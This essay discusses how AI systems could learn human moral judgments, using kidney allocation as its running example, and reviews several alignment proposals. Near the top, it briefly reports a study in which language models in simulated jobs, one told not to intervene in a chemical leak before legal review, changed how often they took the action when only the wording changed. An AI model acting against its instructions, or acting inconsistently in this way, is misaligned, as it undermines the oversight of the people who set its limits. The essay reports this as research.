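- Rewording a case does not change the verdict.
- As one harm grows and everything else stays the same, the verdict may switch once but not back and forth.
- Repeated runs of the same case mostly give the same verdict.
- The system does not choose an option when everyone affected prefers another and the authorities permit it.

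One study tested nine language models in three simulated jobs. In one job, the model monitored a chemical leak and was told not to intervene before a legal review. Rewording alone changed how often a model took the action in question by up to 99 percentage points, and no model behaved coherently across all three jobs.

These conditions can disqualify a system, but meeting them doesn't show that its moral judgments are acceptable. A system that always picks the option with the higher linear score meets the first three, whatever its weights. The third condition would also count against a deliberate lottery between equal claims. A consistent system can still hide reasonable disagreement, as *Who Gets the Kidney?* warns, unless it reports how divided people are.

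### A shortcut that its user would disown

Suppose a committee member follows a rule she stands by when two patients differ in a few respects. When they differ in many, she gives up and chooses the less obese patient. After someone points this out, she says obesity should not have decided those cases. If patients differ in many respects in 30 per cent of pairs, and the shortcut agrees with her own rule in half of those, two candidate models compare as follows.

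| | Model with the shortcut | Model of the rule she endorses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of her answers it predicts | 100% | 85% |
| Does it match how she decided? | Yes | Only in the simpler cases |
| Share of its choices she would endorse | 85% | 100% |

The model with the shortcut scores better on both accuracy and fidelity. But a system that acted on it would choose the wrong patient, by her own standards, in 15 per cent of pairs.

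The hospital can resolve this conflict by using one model to describe her and another to make decisions. The first model reveals the shortcut, which the second would leave hidden among its errors. Once she has seen and rejected the shortcut, the system can follow the rest of her rule. The same approach worked for criminal records, which belonged in the model for fitting but not for ranking patients.

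### Correcting people's judgments

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want a system to predict what people would judge if they were informed, rational and impartial. They take the idea partly from US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it.

To measure the effect of ignorance, researchers could give participants different amounts of information and see how their judgments change. To look for confusion, they could describe patients by three, six or nine features. If someone gives a feature great weight only when there are nine, the complexity may have confused them. But Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that confusion is hard to distinguish from a weight that depends on context, so a designer who corrected for it might delete a real interaction. They also say they have not tested all of these methods.

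*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) objects that any such correction brings in norms from outside people's preferences, because someone has to decide what counts as full information and which influences distort a judgment. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg answer the general objection well by pointing out that people already accept these standards, since they criticise one another's judgments as ignorant or biased. Their answer is less convincing for particular cases, because two people can agree that bias is wrong and still disagree about whether favouring parents is biased or justified. *Constructive Alignment* adds that people have preferences at several levels, from immediate wishes to long-term commitments, and that it is unclear which level should have authority.

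Corrections are easier to defend when the person can confirm them. If a model predicts that someone would give more weight to waiting time after learning how long patients survive on dialysis, researchers can share that information and ask again. They have no comparable test for a prediction about what the person would think without any bias.

### Must a machine copy human limits?

In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) give a different reason not to imitate people. They argue that anyone with limited time and computing power must trade off how many individuals and relationships they distinguish (breadth) against how far ahead they follow the consequences (depth). Human judgments reflect this compromise, so a machine that copies them may inherit limits it could have avoided.

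The worked example has a social network of two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links the two sides. Sanctioning someone reduces polarisation immediately but causes resentment, which then spreads. The table shows the value of two policies (higher is better).

| Steps considered | Sanction the extremists only | Sanction the connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
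| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A planner that looks two steps ahead also sanctions the connector, which leads to a long-run loss of about 0.32. Looking further ahead fixes the mistake, unless the planner's description of the network groups the extremists and the connector as a single unit. The planner must then treat all three alike, so it can't choose the better policy however far ahead it looks. A hypothesis class that omits a morally important distinction has the same effect.

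The weakness of this argument is that it takes the measure of value as given. Kanwal and colleagues assume that the planner already knows how bad polarisation is, and say that they are not arguing for any particular moral values. Greater computing power can help a system pursue a goal, but it doesn't show that the goal is right. Human judgments are the obvious place to look for the right goal.

A reasonable compromise is to learn from people which outcomes matter and use the machine to forecast those outcomes. A hospital could ask the public how much it matters that a child keeps a parent, and use medical data to estimate how long each patient would live. This division has limits, because people also care how an outcome is brought about, as the examples of killing and letting die showed.

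### Learning reasons as well as choices

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise the "preferentist" approach, which assumes that AI systems should satisfy people's preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence of these things and should not be the target. They think a system should instead follow norms that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that current methods for fine-tuning language models treat preferences as if they were uniform and unchanging.

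Part of this criticism does not apply to moral preferences. Someone who chooses which patient should get a kidney is applying a norm of fair allocation, not saying what would benefit them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say the same about annotators who judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmless. The rest does apply, since a choice between two patients does not include the reason for it.

Edelman and colleagues argue that even choosing which questions to ask requires a theory of value. To find out whether someone values integrity, a researcher might ask when they would put kindness before the truth, but to know that this question is relevant, the researcher already needs some idea of what integrity is. Written principles have a different problem. A system told to "be helpful" still has to work out whether that means giving a student the answers to a take-home exam.

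They propose "thick models of value", which specify what can count as a value and how values support one another. One version records what a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice. Participants in its interviews consider, for example, how a chatbot should reply to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A simple preference model would record whether the participant wants the chatbot to recommend an abortion. The thick model would record criteria for a good reply, such as kindness or compassion. People who disagree about abortion might agree on these criteria.

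A sceptic can reply that a thick model is just another hypothesis class, with more moral assumptions built in. Edelman and colleagues accept that they are taking a position on the form of values, and compare it to a grammar that leaves people free to say what they like. The comparison is only partly convincing, because one of the approaches they describe excludes criteria that merely serve some further end, such as acquiring wealth, and some people would dispute that exclusion. In their summary, Edelman and colleagues call thick models "still mostly theoretical", but researchers can already adopt part of the proposal by asking respondents for reasons and checking whether those reasons predict their later choices.

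*Position* (2026), a workshop paper whose subtitle calls for aligning AI "to our aspirations, not our flaws", argues that AI should not follow aggregated human preferences at all, because even coherent and legitimate preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction. But people disagree about aspirations too, and anyone who chooses among them still relies on human judgment.

### What people could agree to

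Contractualists look for principles that people with different values could accept through a fair process. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes this as a basis for AI, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a similar approach. They expect people to agree much more easily on a limited set of norms than on a complete ranking of outcomes.

In kidney allocation, people would have to agree on rules rather than individual cases, because in any single case the patient who doesn't get the kidney has a very serious objection. People who did not yet know whether they would need a kidney might agree that waiting time should count and wealth should not. They could agree for different reasons, without having to state an exact weight for every feature.

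The main difficulty is finding out what people would agree to. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* concedes that it is seldom possible to determine what ideal negotiators would decide, and suggests using approximations. But a system that predicts an agreement needs a model of what people would accept, so someone still has to choose a hypothesis class for that model.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that failing to agree often does little harm, because each party can use its own system. This holds for writing assistants but not for kidney allocation, since giving a kidney to one patient means withholding it from another. A hospital therefore needs agreement on at least the features and the procedure for settling disputes.

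### From "people judge this right" to "the machine should do it"

Suppose a model predicts that 70 per cent of the public would give a kidney to patient A. The hospital's system should choose A only if several further claims are true:

1. The prediction is correct for this case.
2. People's judgments are good evidence of what is right, or people are entitled to have them followed.
3. No right, law or other stronger reason rules the choice out.
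4. The hospital may leave the decision to a machine.

The first claim is factual, and a wrong hypothesis class can make it false. The second can be true in either of two ways. If judgments serve as evidence, their value depends on how reliable people are. When 101 people judge independently and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time, but this falls to about 16 per cent if each person's chance is 45 per cent. Real judgments are not fully independent, and there is no set of known correct answers against which to measure anyone's reliability. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg therefore treat even corrected judgments only as evidence of what is right.

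If people are entitled to have their judgments followed, the hospital does not have to prove that the majority is right. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg argue that the public pays for public hospitals and so has some right to see its values represented in them. A fair procedure can support this claim, much as an election can give a government authority without proving that its policies are wise. But the people affected need a real say and need to know what they are deciding, so a questionnaire does not count as a vote on who should get a kidney if respondents thought it was only research.

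A predicted vote also lacks the authority of an actual vote. A public body could solve this by approving the system itself, including its features, its exclusions and the way it combines people's views. The system's authority in a new case would then come from that approval rather than from a guess about how people would have voted. The public body should also hear complaints and be able to withdraw its approval.

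A fair procedure cannot make a wrong prediction correct or remove the limits in the third claim. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish the rule that combines people's answers from the standard that makes a decision right. In their example, most users say they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories. Counting their answers equally may measure enjoyment well, but copyright holders might still deserve a veto. On the fourth claim, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want the doctor to keep the final decision for the foreseeable future.

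This suggests dividing the choice of hypothesis class among several groups. Patients and the public can propose features and say which ones they object to. A body that answers to them can decide what to exclude and whether to restrict any weights. Statisticians can then test the remaining classes, choose among them, and explain which preferences each one cannot represent.

### What a careful builder can do

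Builders can find out where the choice of class matters without first settling these debates. The test suggested for participant P4 was to ask about the pairs on which two fitted models disagree, and it also works with more classes and more people. Builders could fit a linear model, a two-stage model and a tree that scores each patient, then compare the ones that predict new answers about equally well. The choice of class decides who gets the kidney wherever these models disagree. Computer scientists use a similar method, called query by committee, to choose training questions.

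Agreement between two models is stronger evidence that they are right if they tend to make different mistakes. This is true even if each model is right about 90 per cent of pairs.

| Pairs both models get wrong | Pairs on which they disagree | Accuracy when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 1% | 18% | 98.8% |
| 5% | 10% | 94.4% |
| 10% | 0% | 90% |

Two similar neural networks might rarely disagree, so their agreement would provide little reassurance. A comparison is more useful when the hypothesis classes make different assumptions about how people judge.

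The builders should send the disputed pairs back to the respondents, ask for their reasons, and ask whether they would want a hospital to follow the same rule. They should also repeat some pairs later to check for noise. If the answers consistently support a threshold for dependents, the builders can drop the linear model. If the answers reveal a shortcut that the respondent rejects, the builders should keep it out of the system that makes decisions. If people still disagree after thinking about the reasons, collecting more answers is unlikely to settle the matter. The hospital then needs an openly adopted policy for such cases, such as a committee decision or a lottery.

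Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest a similar check for the surgeon at 3 a.m. A model trained on the surgeon's own judgments and corrected for ignorance and bias would predict what the surgeon would say under better conditions. If it disagreed with the surgeon's present choice, the surgeon would have a reason to think again or consult the ethics committee. Often there will not be time to consult the committee, so it would be better to run the competing models on past waiting lists and let the committee discuss the common disagreements during working hours.

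Models can also agree because they all lack the same feature. Builders should send people a random sample of the cases where the models agree, with the patients' fuller records, and ask whether the models leave out anything important.
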